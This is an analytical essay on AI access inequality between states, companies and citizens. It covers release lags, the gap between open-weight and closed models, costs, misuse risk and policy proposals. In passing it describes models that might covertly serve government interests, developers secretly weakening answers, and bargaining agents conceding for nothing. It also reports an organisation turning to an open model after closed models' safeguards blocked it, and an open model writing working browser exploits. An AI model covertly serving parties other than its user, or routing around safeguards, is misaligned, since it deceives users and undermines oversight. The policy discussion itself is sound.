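Duvenaud expects states to keep an advantage over their own citizens. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he says everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, then asks about someone who wants to organise a really effective protest, or a coup. He doubts a government could remain stable if it let AI organise effectively against it, so he expects the government to have AI that does whatever it is told, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions" that aren't allowed to be fully aligned to their users.

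That is mainly a prediction about the models' loyalty. Wiblin's written summary presents it as a prediction about capability, in which the state keeps the most capable models for itself. The difference matters because tests of ability would not reveal that a highly capable model quietly puts the government's interests first.

Duvenaud's reasoning starts from mass unemployment. Governments can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30–40% of people were free all day and had AI to help them plan, he thinks a state that allowed as much protest as now would collapse. The state would also no longer need people to move around freely to get to work.

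The prediction about strength is easier to check. In 2026 the public had to wait for a frontier model in three well-documented cases:

| Model | Who imposed the wait | Length | What the public then got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | Anthropic | 63 days | Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters |
| Fable 5, shut off 12 June | The US government | 19 days | The same model with a stricter filter |
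| GPT-5.6 Sol, previewed 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | The same model |

All three waits have ended, and the longest was Anthropic's own choice. The 19 days without Fable gave American officials little advantage over citizens because Anthropic had shut off every customer, although some American organisations got Mythos 5 back five days before the public got Fable back.

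The ratio for a fixed lag gives a rough estimate of how much such delays matter. If the help people get from the newest model doubles every six months, a 13-day head start gives about 5% more help and a 63-day one about 27% more. Officials may have had longer with GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had been previewing it to them for about a month before the limited release. A six-week head start would have given them about 18% more help, if they could use the model and weren't just told about it. But if the help doubled every month, even 13 days would give about 35% more.

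So far, the strongest models have stayed with the companies that made them rather than with the state. The preview system covers only models that developers intend to release, and Anthropic's current pause on releasing new frontier models is its own decision, though public records can't rule out a secret arrangement. But this is weak evidence about the future Duvenaud has in mind, because the US government still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI companies still need customers, who will complain if a model disappears.

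The evidence on loyalty is mixed. None of Fable's known filters would stop someone from planning a march. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused to remove limits on how the military could use its models, which shows that the American state doesn't automatically get AI that does whatever it is told. The dispute also shows that the government will punish a company for refusing.

China is closer to what Duvenaud describes. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The rules don't apply to companies and research institutes that use AI without offering it to the public, so these institutions can legally use an AI adviser without the political restrictions placed on the ones Chinese citizens get.

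An independent group could look for the same thing in American models. It would ask each new release to help plan a lawful protest and vary only the target, which might be the federal government, a large company or a foreign government. Experienced organisers would then have to rate the plans with the targets' names removed, because counting refusals would miss answers that a developer had secretly weakened, as Anthropic did with some in June. If the plans aimed at the federal government were consistently worse, users would have good reason to suspect that the model partly served someone else's interests.

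## Estimating how far open-weight models close the gap

A union or ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without anyone's permission. When Anthropic shut off Fable for 19 days in June, its customers had to find another source of advice, while people who ran a Chinese model on their own machines were unaffected. The value of that protection depends on how good the downloaded model is and what it costs to run.

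### What the owner of a copy controls

Customers who rent a model can also lose access to it for routine reasons. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* mentions rate limits, sudden price changes and retirement on 60 days' notice. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in June, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working. Only the owner can change a downloaded copy, so the developer can't later add a stricter filter or secretly weaken the answers. The owner's questions also stay private, and she can train the model further on her own documents, sometimes in hours on a single high-end chip.

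The developer still shapes the model before publishing it. Training can leave refusals or a political slant in the weights, and most developers don't release their training data, so a user who suspects a slant can't trace its source. Licences add further limits. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Alibaba published a small Qwen model under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the largest one. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights. Even if it does, a developer would struggle to enforce a licence against someone with a private copy, but it could threaten a company that runs the model for paying customers.

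Most people would use an open-weight model through a company that runs it for them, known as a host. The host can filter answers, keep records or raise its price, much as OpenAI can. But where the licence allows it, other hosts can offer the same weights, so a dissatisfied customer can switch hosts and keep using the same model.

### Measuring the lag in months and in points

There are two common ways to express how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. One is the difference in their scores on a set of tests. The other is how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score:

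lag = today's date − the date a closed model first scored at least as high

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the second method to a long-running index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best closed model on general sale at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points higher than Kimi.

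The two measures can disagree because a lag in months grows by a day every day, even if closed developers release nothing, whereas the gap in points grows only when a closed model improves, and then it can jump overnight. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to the 95.5 that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored on the same scale. But GPT-4o had come out in May, so users of open models had waited seven months for similar performance.

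Closed models also improve in steps, so a small difference in score can produce a large difference in lag. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 on Raschka's index, only 14 points below Kimi. But its lag was 177 days, nearly twice Kimi's, because the first closed model to reach 323 was Fable 5 in June and the first to reach 337 was Fable 5.1 in September.

The choice of tests matters even more. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index, a separate score for comparing current models. The gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed. The new index relies more on private tests, whose questions or answers developers can't see. Models can score higher on public tests because developers deliberately prepared them or because the questions turned up in their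 training data.

Two other comparisons fit that explanation. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Amazon (2026) also published results for competitors' models when it launched Ergo on 1 December. Kimi beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on a public programming test but lost by 85.3 to 58.6 on private tasks taken from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon chose those tasks and Ergo beat Kimi on them, so the choice may favour Ergo, but Amazon had no obvious reason to favour Opus.

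### Estimates from 2026

The gap between open-weight and closed models in Artificial Analysis' scores changed a lot within two weeks. On 27 October, the best model that anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below even Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest model, at 36. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the gap fell to 12 when its weights came out eight days later. Then Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scores 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the gap grew to 19.

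Estimates of the lag in months are somewhat steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several. In May, Epoch put the average lag on its general index at four months, up from three in October 2025. Its most recent figure, six to seven months for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, covers only hacking and other cybersecurity skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for the same kind of skill, down from six to ten months.

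According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the lag at about 4.4 months. It used data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch's.

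| Estimate by | What it covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index | 3 December | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 16 October | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | September | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity only | Summer | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Average on a general index since January | 29 May | 4 months |

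In general ability, the best open-weight model is probably three to four months behind the best model on sale, or more if private tests are more reliable. Epoch AI, which estimates the gap at four months, compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

It is tempting to extend the trend. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed model's doubling, and open models would make that up in about 11 months:

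0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 10.7

That would close the gap in the summer of 2027, but a similar forecast has already failed. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line for the lag to zero on that date. When that date came, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Epoch AI's average lag of four months, from May, was closer.

None of these figures measures strategic advice. The nearest evidence is from tests of office and legal work. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces a table of results that Moonshot published with Kimi K3.1 Pro. On AA-Briefcase, the test of office work, Kimi's Elo rating was 1,678 and Opus 5.5's was 1,803, which means Kimi would win about one comparison in three. Kimi narrowly beat Fable 5.1 on the same test and on a legal one. But on a set of very hard questions about specialist knowledge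 and reasoning, Kimi got 39% and GPT-6 Astra got 66%. An open-weight model may therefore draft a good letter to management and still miss an obscure provision of employment law.

Ordinary users barely notice the difference between open-weight models like Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 and the leading model. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists both open models at 1,482 on Arena in late November and the leader at 1,527. At those ratings, people would prefer either open model's answer to the leader's about 44% of the time. These votes may reflect tone and layout as much as substance.

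### Adding the models that developers keep

All of these estimates compare open models with closed models already on sale. Raschka notes that the closed models' developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The lag behind AI companies' own staff is therefore the estimated lag plus the delay before the companies release their models to the public.

Nobody outside the companies knows how long their staff have a model before the public gets one of the same class. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses a chart in which OpenAI's next internal model is clearly better than GPT-6.2 at predicting text, but the chart doesn't show how many months ahead it is. Three to six months is a reasonable guess. The public waited 63 days for a model of Mythos Preview's class, but the full lag was longer because Anthropic's staff had Mythos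 Preview before the company announced it.

| | Behind the public frontier | Public frontier behind internal models (a guess) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 3–6 months | 9–13 months |
| General ability | 3–4 months | 3–6 months | 6–10 months |

If the help people get from the newest model doubles every six months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means AI companies' staff get two to three times as much help as someone using the best open model. They get 1.4 to 2 times as much help as a subscriber who is 3 to 6 months behind them. Most of the open model user's disadvantage could therefore come from the companies' release decisions, which also affect subscribers. The release pause Anthropic announced on 30 November increases the lag in the middle column every day.

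A free user might compare herself with a subscriber rather than with Anthropic's staff. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, ten points above Haiku 5.5, one of the two models that Anthropic offers for free. The best open model could be an improvement for her if she can find a way to run it.

### What it costs to run one

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. IT之家 puts the full-precision file at about 5.6 terabytes and a compressed version at about 1.4. To answer quickly, the hardware has to hold the weights in fast memory. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so the compressed version would fill 44 of them. At $2,000 a card, roughly the launch price, that is $88,000, not counting the computers to put them in. Smaller models need much less hardware but are further behind. On an older version of Artificial Analysis' index, Mozilla put the best open model that fits on one server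 at 52.6 points, 10 behind the leader, and the best that fits on one chip at 40, 23 behind. Even the one-chip model may need a chip made for data centres. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

The next option is to rent chips. Tom's Hardware reports that vLLM, a program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based. Mozilla listed 64 or more for serving many users. At an illustrative $5 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $28,800 for a month of continuous use. A ministry with an AI budget of $50,000 a month could afford that, and a union of 10,000 members would pay $2.88 per member. Someone also has to install the model, secure it and keep it running. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*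 gives this as the main reason that 73% of large enterprises have adopted closed AI and only 57% use open models, although Mozilla found open and closed models nearly equal in several kinds of work.

Hosts are far cheaper for anyone who asks only a few questions. The union official's analysis of her dispute would cost:

| Model | Weights | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost of the analysis |
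|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 and $40 | $8.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 and $10 | $2.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 and $10 | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $1.40 and $4.40 | $1.14 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | $1 and $3 | $0.80 |

The prices for Kimi come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and those for Ergo from Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*. Renting eight chips to run Kimi herself would be cheaper for the official than using a host only if she used it more than about 14,400 times a month. Kimi also costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model that scored nine points higher in October, so anyone who only wants good advice at a low price has little reason to choose the best open model over it. Kimi's advantages are privacy and the certainty that nobody can take it away, but a user who relies on a host gets less of both.

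### Free weights and expensive answers

If answer quality depends mainly on how much inference compute the user can pay for, publishing the weights removes the smaller obstacle. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is nearly twice the 12-point gap between Kimi and Opus at full effort. A large firm can also download Kimi, train it on the firm's private records of past settlements and run it a thousand times on a draft contract. Open weights therefore improve the firm's adviser as well as the union's, and the firm can do more with them.

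In the same figures, Kimi at full effort beats Opus at low effort by 11 points. A user on a small budget who gives an open model time to think can therefore do better than one who runs the leading closed model at low effort.

Open weights look more useful for noticing the drift than for winning against the people who gain from it, since noticing depends on an adviser's absolute rather than relative skill. The drift would take years, so a warning that arrives six months late is still early. RedMonk argues that a model only needs to be good enough for practical work, and judges that open models reached that level between April and July. It compared them with the closed models of November 2025, which it considers far more useful than any earlier models. Such a warning could also be cheap. In a chart Willison describes, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about $0.028 per test task, while the models that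 beat it cost between $0.40 and $3. If checking the news for signs of lost influence took as much work as one of those tasks, an hourly check with V4 Flash would cost about $20 a month.

But a model that is good enough for programming and office work may not be able to pick out the institutional changes after which people lost influence. Nobody has tested whether any model, open or closed, can do this. Kimi's weak results on specialist knowledge are a reason for caution, because an adviser that doesn't know tax law may miss a harmful clause in a tax bill. An open-weight model would at least be easy to test, since the version that passed would remain available after the developer replaced it.

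### What could widen the lag

The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, and the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips. A developer with fewer chips trains more slowly and can serve fewer paying customers. The effect on the lag depends on how often new models come out:

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

If a new leading open-weight model comes out every four months and is 64 days behind the frontier at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, the average lag is about 124 days. If chip controls stretched the time between releases to eight months, the average lag would be about 184 days, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Each new model would probably be further behind, because the developer would have less computing power for training. Chip controls haven't stopped Chinese developers so far. AI Central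 notes that Zhipu (Z.ai) trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's chips.

Closed developers are also trying to stop others from copying their models by distillation, which means training on the models' answers. In July, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this improperly. When Fable's classifiers suspect distillation, a weaker model already answers instead. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models internal, copiers will have no answers from those models to train on. It is hard to estimate how much this would widen the lag, because outsiders can't easily measure how much open models benefit from distillation.

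The White House also hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. On Raschka's figures, the best open model left to an American company would then be Ergo, and the company's lag would grow from 93 days to 177. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of that week.

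Some developers may stop publishing their best models even if no government tells them to. Meta, once the best-known open developer, did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, though Amazon's comparisons in December include a "Muse Spark Open" that is well behind Kimi. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. RedMonk finds that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and that the reasons for the delay have become more commercial and less about safety. Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1.

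Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their best models closed. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from May to September 2025. Companies that publish weights usually need another source of money, such as Nvidia's chip sales, Amazon's cloud business or Chinese state funds. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and that the long-run gap depends more on economics than ability. If that is right, the lag could widen just as AI becomes valuable enough to take over most work, because giving away a leading model would then mean giving up more revenue.

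### Misuse and the case against open release

A criminal who uses an open-weight model as an adviser can keep it permanently, just as a union can. AISI argues that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In one of Epoch's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 per attack. Each needed only one click from the victim. The model worked from the code for security fixes, which Mozilla publishes before the update reaches everyone's computer.

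AISI sees the lag as useful because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws before a model of similar ability is free to download. A lag of four to seven months gives them less time than the earlier lag of six to ten months, and even Anthropic's partners have found flaws faster than they could fix them. Helping ordinary citizens by having open models catch up would therefore also leave defenders less time.

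Supporters of open release reply that defenders need these models too. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was hit by a cyberattack, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Vetted access would also have helped Hugging Face without giving such gangs access, but only if the company had been approved before the attack.

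Critics also fear that open models will help people make biological weapons. One reply, cited by RedMonk, is that building a biological or nuclear weapon is much harder than attacking software because it takes materials and equipment as well as knowledge. That makes the danger less immediate, but a single success could kill far more people than any cyberattack, and the weights would still be available if building such a weapon became easier.

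The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the weights of models that can write attacks like the ones on Firefox, but it has little to do with advice on a pay dispute or a tax bill. A company that rents out a model can filter hacking requests and answer everything else. Those filters no longer apply once it publishes the weights, so a developer worried about hacking has to withhold the whole model, including its advice, or try to keep the dangerous skills out of it during training. In August, the US government's voluntary reviews reportedly didn't cover open models, which left each developer to decide whether its model was safe to publish.

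## Choosing measures that would widen access

Greenblatt would not focus on publishing weights as a way to widen access. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he argues that forcing companies to publish highly capable models would be hard to achieve and very dangerous, and that models run locally will struggle to compete with those of the big developers. He and others have proposed alternatives, each of which addresses only some causes of the access gap (non-release, release lag, safeguards, cost, and the lack of tuning tools).

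### A loyal representative for every person

Greenblatt wants everyone to have an aligned AI representative that would defend its owner's interests and tell her when she seems to be making a mistake by her own standards, unless she asked it not to. He isn't sure that such representatives would arrive in time, but he thinks outside pressure on AI companies could make them available sooner.

He doesn't explain who would run or pay for them. A critic in the comments pointed out that someone would have to train each model to be loyal to its user and cover the computing costs of people who no longer earn anything. The critic expected powerful people to capture any such system, because nothing would threaten them more. A government could make the reasonable-sounding demand that every representative obey the law before its user, and then change the law. If it banned strikes in the insurance industry,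 for example, the union official's representative would have to stop helping her plan one.

Even if nobody captures the system, Kulveit's objection about unequal computing power remains. Another commenter thought a government running tens of thousands of strong models would persuade the weaker model representing a citizen to accept whatever the government wanted. The citizen would then get bad advice even though her model was entirely loyal to her.

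The critic's last objection is that a worker whom robots outperform has nothing to bargain with, however good the advice she gets. Greenblatt's answer is mostly that people should negotiate while they still have power. A claims clerk whose employer still needs her for two more years can ask for shares in the company or a say in how it automates, but advice to do so is worth very little once the employer has replaced her.

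In reply to the capture objection, one commenter argued that "the powers that be" are not one group. Silicon Valley's accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have influence in Washington now, but a few years ago they were unwelcome in many circles there. If several factions have strong models, some will try to corrupt the scheme and others will defend it. The commenter still expected middlemen to skim something off, as they do with most public spending.

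This reply is convincing about capture by a single faction but weaker where the factions agree, since any party in government might like representatives that put the law first. Competition between suppliers would help, because a citizen who distrusted one representative could switch to another.

### Rights to tune a model and to switch

Greenblatt's first choice is a rule that would create such competition by requiring AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models. Companies could do this through tools that independent inspectors check, or by handing the weights to secure third parties that run the service. Several firms could then sell different versions of the same frontier model and compete on how well they serve users. For example, a federation of unions might commission a version that takes the employee's side in a dispute. Greenblatt compares this to rules that split up telecoms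 companies, and to Chromium, the software that many rival web browsers are built on.

Under this proposal, developers could no longer use their terms of service to pick their customers, or would at least need a transparent process for banning them. A filter against bioweapons would stay in place. Developers would still earn money whenever anyone used their models, so he thinks they would resist this less than open release.

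A commenter objected that closed developers have power because they make large profits and have better AI than the public. Open weights address the profits and more frequent releases address the gap in AI, but tuning rights address neither. Someone replied that firms selling tuned versions could take some of the profit, and that the public could safely use models too dangerous to publish. The objection is right that tuning rights don't give the public newer models, but it ignores the question of whose interests a model serves. If Duvenaud's fear is correct and citizens get capable models that covertly favor someone else, newer models won't solve the problem, but the retraining that tuning rights allow might.

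It is less clear whether tuning makes a better adviser. The same commenter noted that models already try to be helpful and that few people have data they couldn't paste into a prompt. One essayist who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, the series that popularised that term, expects real loyalty to one user to require training. The bargaining agents that gave away concessions for nothing support his view, since a union with the tools could train that habit out of its agent. Researchers could test this by sending an instructed agent and a tuned one, built on the same model, into the same negotiations.

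The rule would fail if developers offered tools that technically complied but barely worked, which is why Greenblatt wants inspectors. Tuning tools can also leak trade secrets and help people misuse a model. The official would also need a right to take her adviser's records with her, because she probably wouldn't switch if she had to explain three years of the dispute again.

### The same models for evaluators and public-interest groups

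*Model access for third-parties* proposes giving certain outsiders the same model access as the developers' own staff. They include the model evaluators METR and Apollo, forecasters such as Epoch AI, academic labs, grantmakers and some government bodies. The author thinks this could be worth more than increasing those organisations' staff tenfold. He is unsure how many of them need it, and thinks equal access for three to five might bring most of the benefit.

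The list contains no unions, consumer groups or local newspapers, but the argument extends to them. It is strongest for noticing the drift, because if one watchdog with an excellent model finds that a tax bill would weaken voters, it can publish the finding and everyone benefits. But a watchdog's model doesn't help negotiate the official's severance terms, so every weaker party needs its own help to win disputes.

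Philanthropists would pay for the computing power, and the post suggests that they invest in computing companies now so that their funds grow if prices rise. The main drawback for developers is the security risk. One commenter estimated that this risk would barely increase if there were about one outsider for every five staff who already have access.

Some outside evaluators already have part of this access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before release, and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get versions with minimal safeguards. But permission to study a model doesn't include permission to use it for their own work. Someone in the same discussion said that Apollo couldn't use Fable without its filters on AI research.

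Such access depends on the developers' goodwill, which could compromise the watchdogs. Some commenters thought an evaluator with special access might sensibly keep it quiet so that other groups wouldn't pester the company. Others thought secrecy was a terrible idea, and they have the better case, since the public needs to know what its watchdogs can and can't test. The post has a useful test of whether a model is really on general release: could PauseAI UK, which campaigns against AI development, buy it? The same test would show whether a developer reserves special access for organisations it likes.

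### Shorter waits for release

Greenblatt also wants companies to release models more often, which would show the public what AI can do and bring their representatives closer to the companies' internal models. Suppose a developer improves its internal model steadily and spends two months testing each version before releasing it. The public's average lag is then two months plus half the time between releases. Releasing every two months instead of every six would cut the average lag from five months to three without reducing the testing of any version, but the developer would have to pay for three times as many rounds of tests.

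A legal cap on the lag between a model's first internal use and its release, such as 90 days, would go further than Greenblatt does. Developers could avoid the cap by calling a model exploratory, the term Anthropic used for Model 2. A worse problem is that a strict cap could force developers to release a model whose filters don't work. If Anthropic is right about its newest models, such a law would be dangerous this winter.

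Lawmakers could instead limit the staff's advantage. If a model wasn't fit for release by day 90, staff could keep testing it and making it safer, but they couldn't use it to plan the company's lobbying or train its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait is already a small version of this for capabilities research. Inspectors would need to know which models exist inside each company and what staff ask them, so enforcement would be intrusive and leaks would be likely.

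### Free subscriptions in Malta

Governments can make advice cheaper without changing release dates. In May 2026, Malta agreed with OpenAI to give its citizens and residents a free year of ChatGPT Plus. They first have to take a University of Malta course on what AI can do and how to use it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). The offer covers everyone aged 14 and over, including citizens abroad, according to NDTV's *Free ChatGPT Plus For Everyone?* Thian's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access* reports that people can choose Microsoft's Copilot instead.

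More than 29,000 people registered for the course in the first seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By 3 November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. If the two counts are comparable, sign-ups fell from about 4,000 a week to about 1,250. The 32,000 who finished make up 5.6% of Malta's roughly 574,000 residents, or slightly more if children under 14 are excluded.

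At the list price of $240 a year, those 32,000 subscriptions are worth $7.7 million. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* puts the figure for the whole population at about $130 million. Malta's actual payment is secret. The government refused to publish the contract because it contains commercially sensitive information, though it offered to show it in confidence to the opposition politician who asked for it. Voters therefore can't tell whether the deal was worth the money or what else OpenAI got.

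Requiring a course makes sense given the uneven results of the Kenyan trial. But it screens out people with little time or confidence, who may need the help most. The subscriptions last only a year, so the first participants will have to pay or go back to the free version from about May 2027.

### South Korea's public service

South Korea is paying for its own AI service, which will run until 2030 and must use Korean models for at least half of what it offers (Stan, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, 2026). The service could reach many people who don't pay for AI. Of the 23 million Koreans who have used generative AI, 21 million use free versions, according to The Korea Times' *Korean firms to unveil AI service developed under gov't project* (2026).

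Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, are building the service. According to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026), SK Telecom's agent will make phone calls, KT's will help with public services, and Kakao's will cover personal finance and tax. The launch is set for 15 December. In CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, the science minister estimates that the technology is almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services.

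The minister was franker in a cabinet discussion reported in Pressian's *'외국 AI 90% 성능, 공짜로 쓴다'…"12월 15일 '모두의 AI' 정식 서비스*. The original goal had been to match foreign companies' free versions, and he said it would be a lie to claim that Korean models had caught up in reasoning. The 90% figure isn't tied to a named test, so readers can infer little from it about the quality of strategic advice.

The government is supplying 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips this year. From 2027, it plans to spend another 250 billion won ($184 million), partly to secure about 2,000 chips. The companies are aiming for 5 million monthly users. That would work out to $37 per user per year, or about $3 a month, but only about $3.50 a year if all 52 million people joined. The service is supposed to have no usage limits, but with 2,500 users for every chip, it couldn't let many of them run an analysis 1,000 times.

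President Lee Jae Myung has suggested giving people coupons for the service rather than simply making it free, so that providers have to compete for users. He also suggested a "data dividend" for people who share records of how they use AI. Coupons would make capture harder because people could leave a provider they distrusted. But the data dividend could make capture easier, because the records would include things like a campaigner's questions to her AI adviser, which reveal her plans. The people with the least money would be the most tempted to sell such records.

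Liability is unclear too. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* quotes Nik Kairinos, who runs a company that tests AI services. He asks whether the government or the developer would be responsible for bad advice, and points out that many users won't know whose model they are using. The article also raises doubts about whether taxpayers should fund an endless race against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

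A government can also fund models and computing power without running a service. Swiss public universities published their Apertus model in September 2025, along with its training data, so anyone can check that data for a political slant. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, in July 2025. These projects help people who study or build AI, but the union official would benefit only if someone turned the results into an adviser she could use.

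### What $60 billion would buy

The United States has slightly more than 250 million adults. A $20 monthly subscription for 250 million people would cost:

250 million × $20 × 12 = $60 billion a year

This is a little under 1% of federal spending. The actual bill would depend on how many people signed up and what discount the government could get.

South Korea's plan for students suggests how large the discount could be. According to 오, in *李정부 2년차 이색·체감사업...전 국민, 구독료 없이 AI 쓴다*, the 2027 budget sets aside 20 billion won for shared subscriptions, which universities will match. The government expects 60% of 800,000 eligible students to take part, so the combined funding would be about 83,000 won ($61) per student a year, roughly a quarter of the price of ChatGPT Plus. The government says students would otherwise pay 1.88 million won (nearly $1,400), which must cover much more than one $20-a-month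 plan. Nobody has signed a contract at the lower price yet.

| Scenario | Subscribers | Price per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the list price | 250 million | $240 | $60 billion |
| 60% take-up, at the list price | 150 million | $240 | $36 billion |
| 60% take-up, at the planned Korean student price | 150 million | $61 | $9.2 billion |
| Malta's take-up so far, at the list price | 14 million | $240 | $3.3 billion |

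Any of these measures could be worth its cost as a way to notice the drift. Few American households pay for AI, so most subscribers under these measures would get a better adviser than they had before.

The money does much less in a contest. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, doubling every citizen's subscription would cost another $60 billion and shorten the 11-month lead of an opponent who spends ten times as much by:

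ln(2) / ln(13) ≈ 0.27 years, or about three months

An opponent can restore its lead by doubling its budget. For the large firm with an AI budget of $200,000 a month, that costs an extra $2.4 million a year.

A subsidy would do more if people could pool it. Ten thousand union members with $20 of credit a month each would have $200,000 a month between them, as much as the firm. Ordinary subscriptions can't be pooled, so the same money would be better spent on credits or coupons that members can sign over to their union.

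A government could also fund organisations directly. Giving the firm's AI budget to each of 1,000 unions, charities and newspapers would cost $2.4 billion a year, or 4% of the $60 billion. But officials would choose the recipients and might leave out groups that campaign against them. Coupons avoid this because citizens decide who gets the money.

### Rules for dealings between agents

An AI adviser can act for its user only if other organisations will deal with it. Pattison and colleagues propose three principles. First, anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to send an authorised agent instead. Second, the agent should identify whom it acts for, and the platform should publish how it treats agents. Third, platforms should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and should use the least restrictive means that works. American law may be moving the other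 way. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's.

In South Korea, a private agent app called Pickle had more than 400,000 monthly users within about 40 days of its launch. The national railway then blocked it from booking tickets, and the country's three mobile carriers stopped agents from making enquiries for customers. Two of those carriers, SK Telecom and KT, are about to launch their own government-backed agents. If they allowed these agents but kept blocking Pickle, citizens would have fewer providers to switch to.

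Organisations have good reasons for some limits on agents. Agents disrupted the national health insurer's customer service by repeatedly asking for information after staff had said that only the person concerned could have a consultation. Requiring agents to prove their authority would address the concern about identity without banning all of them.

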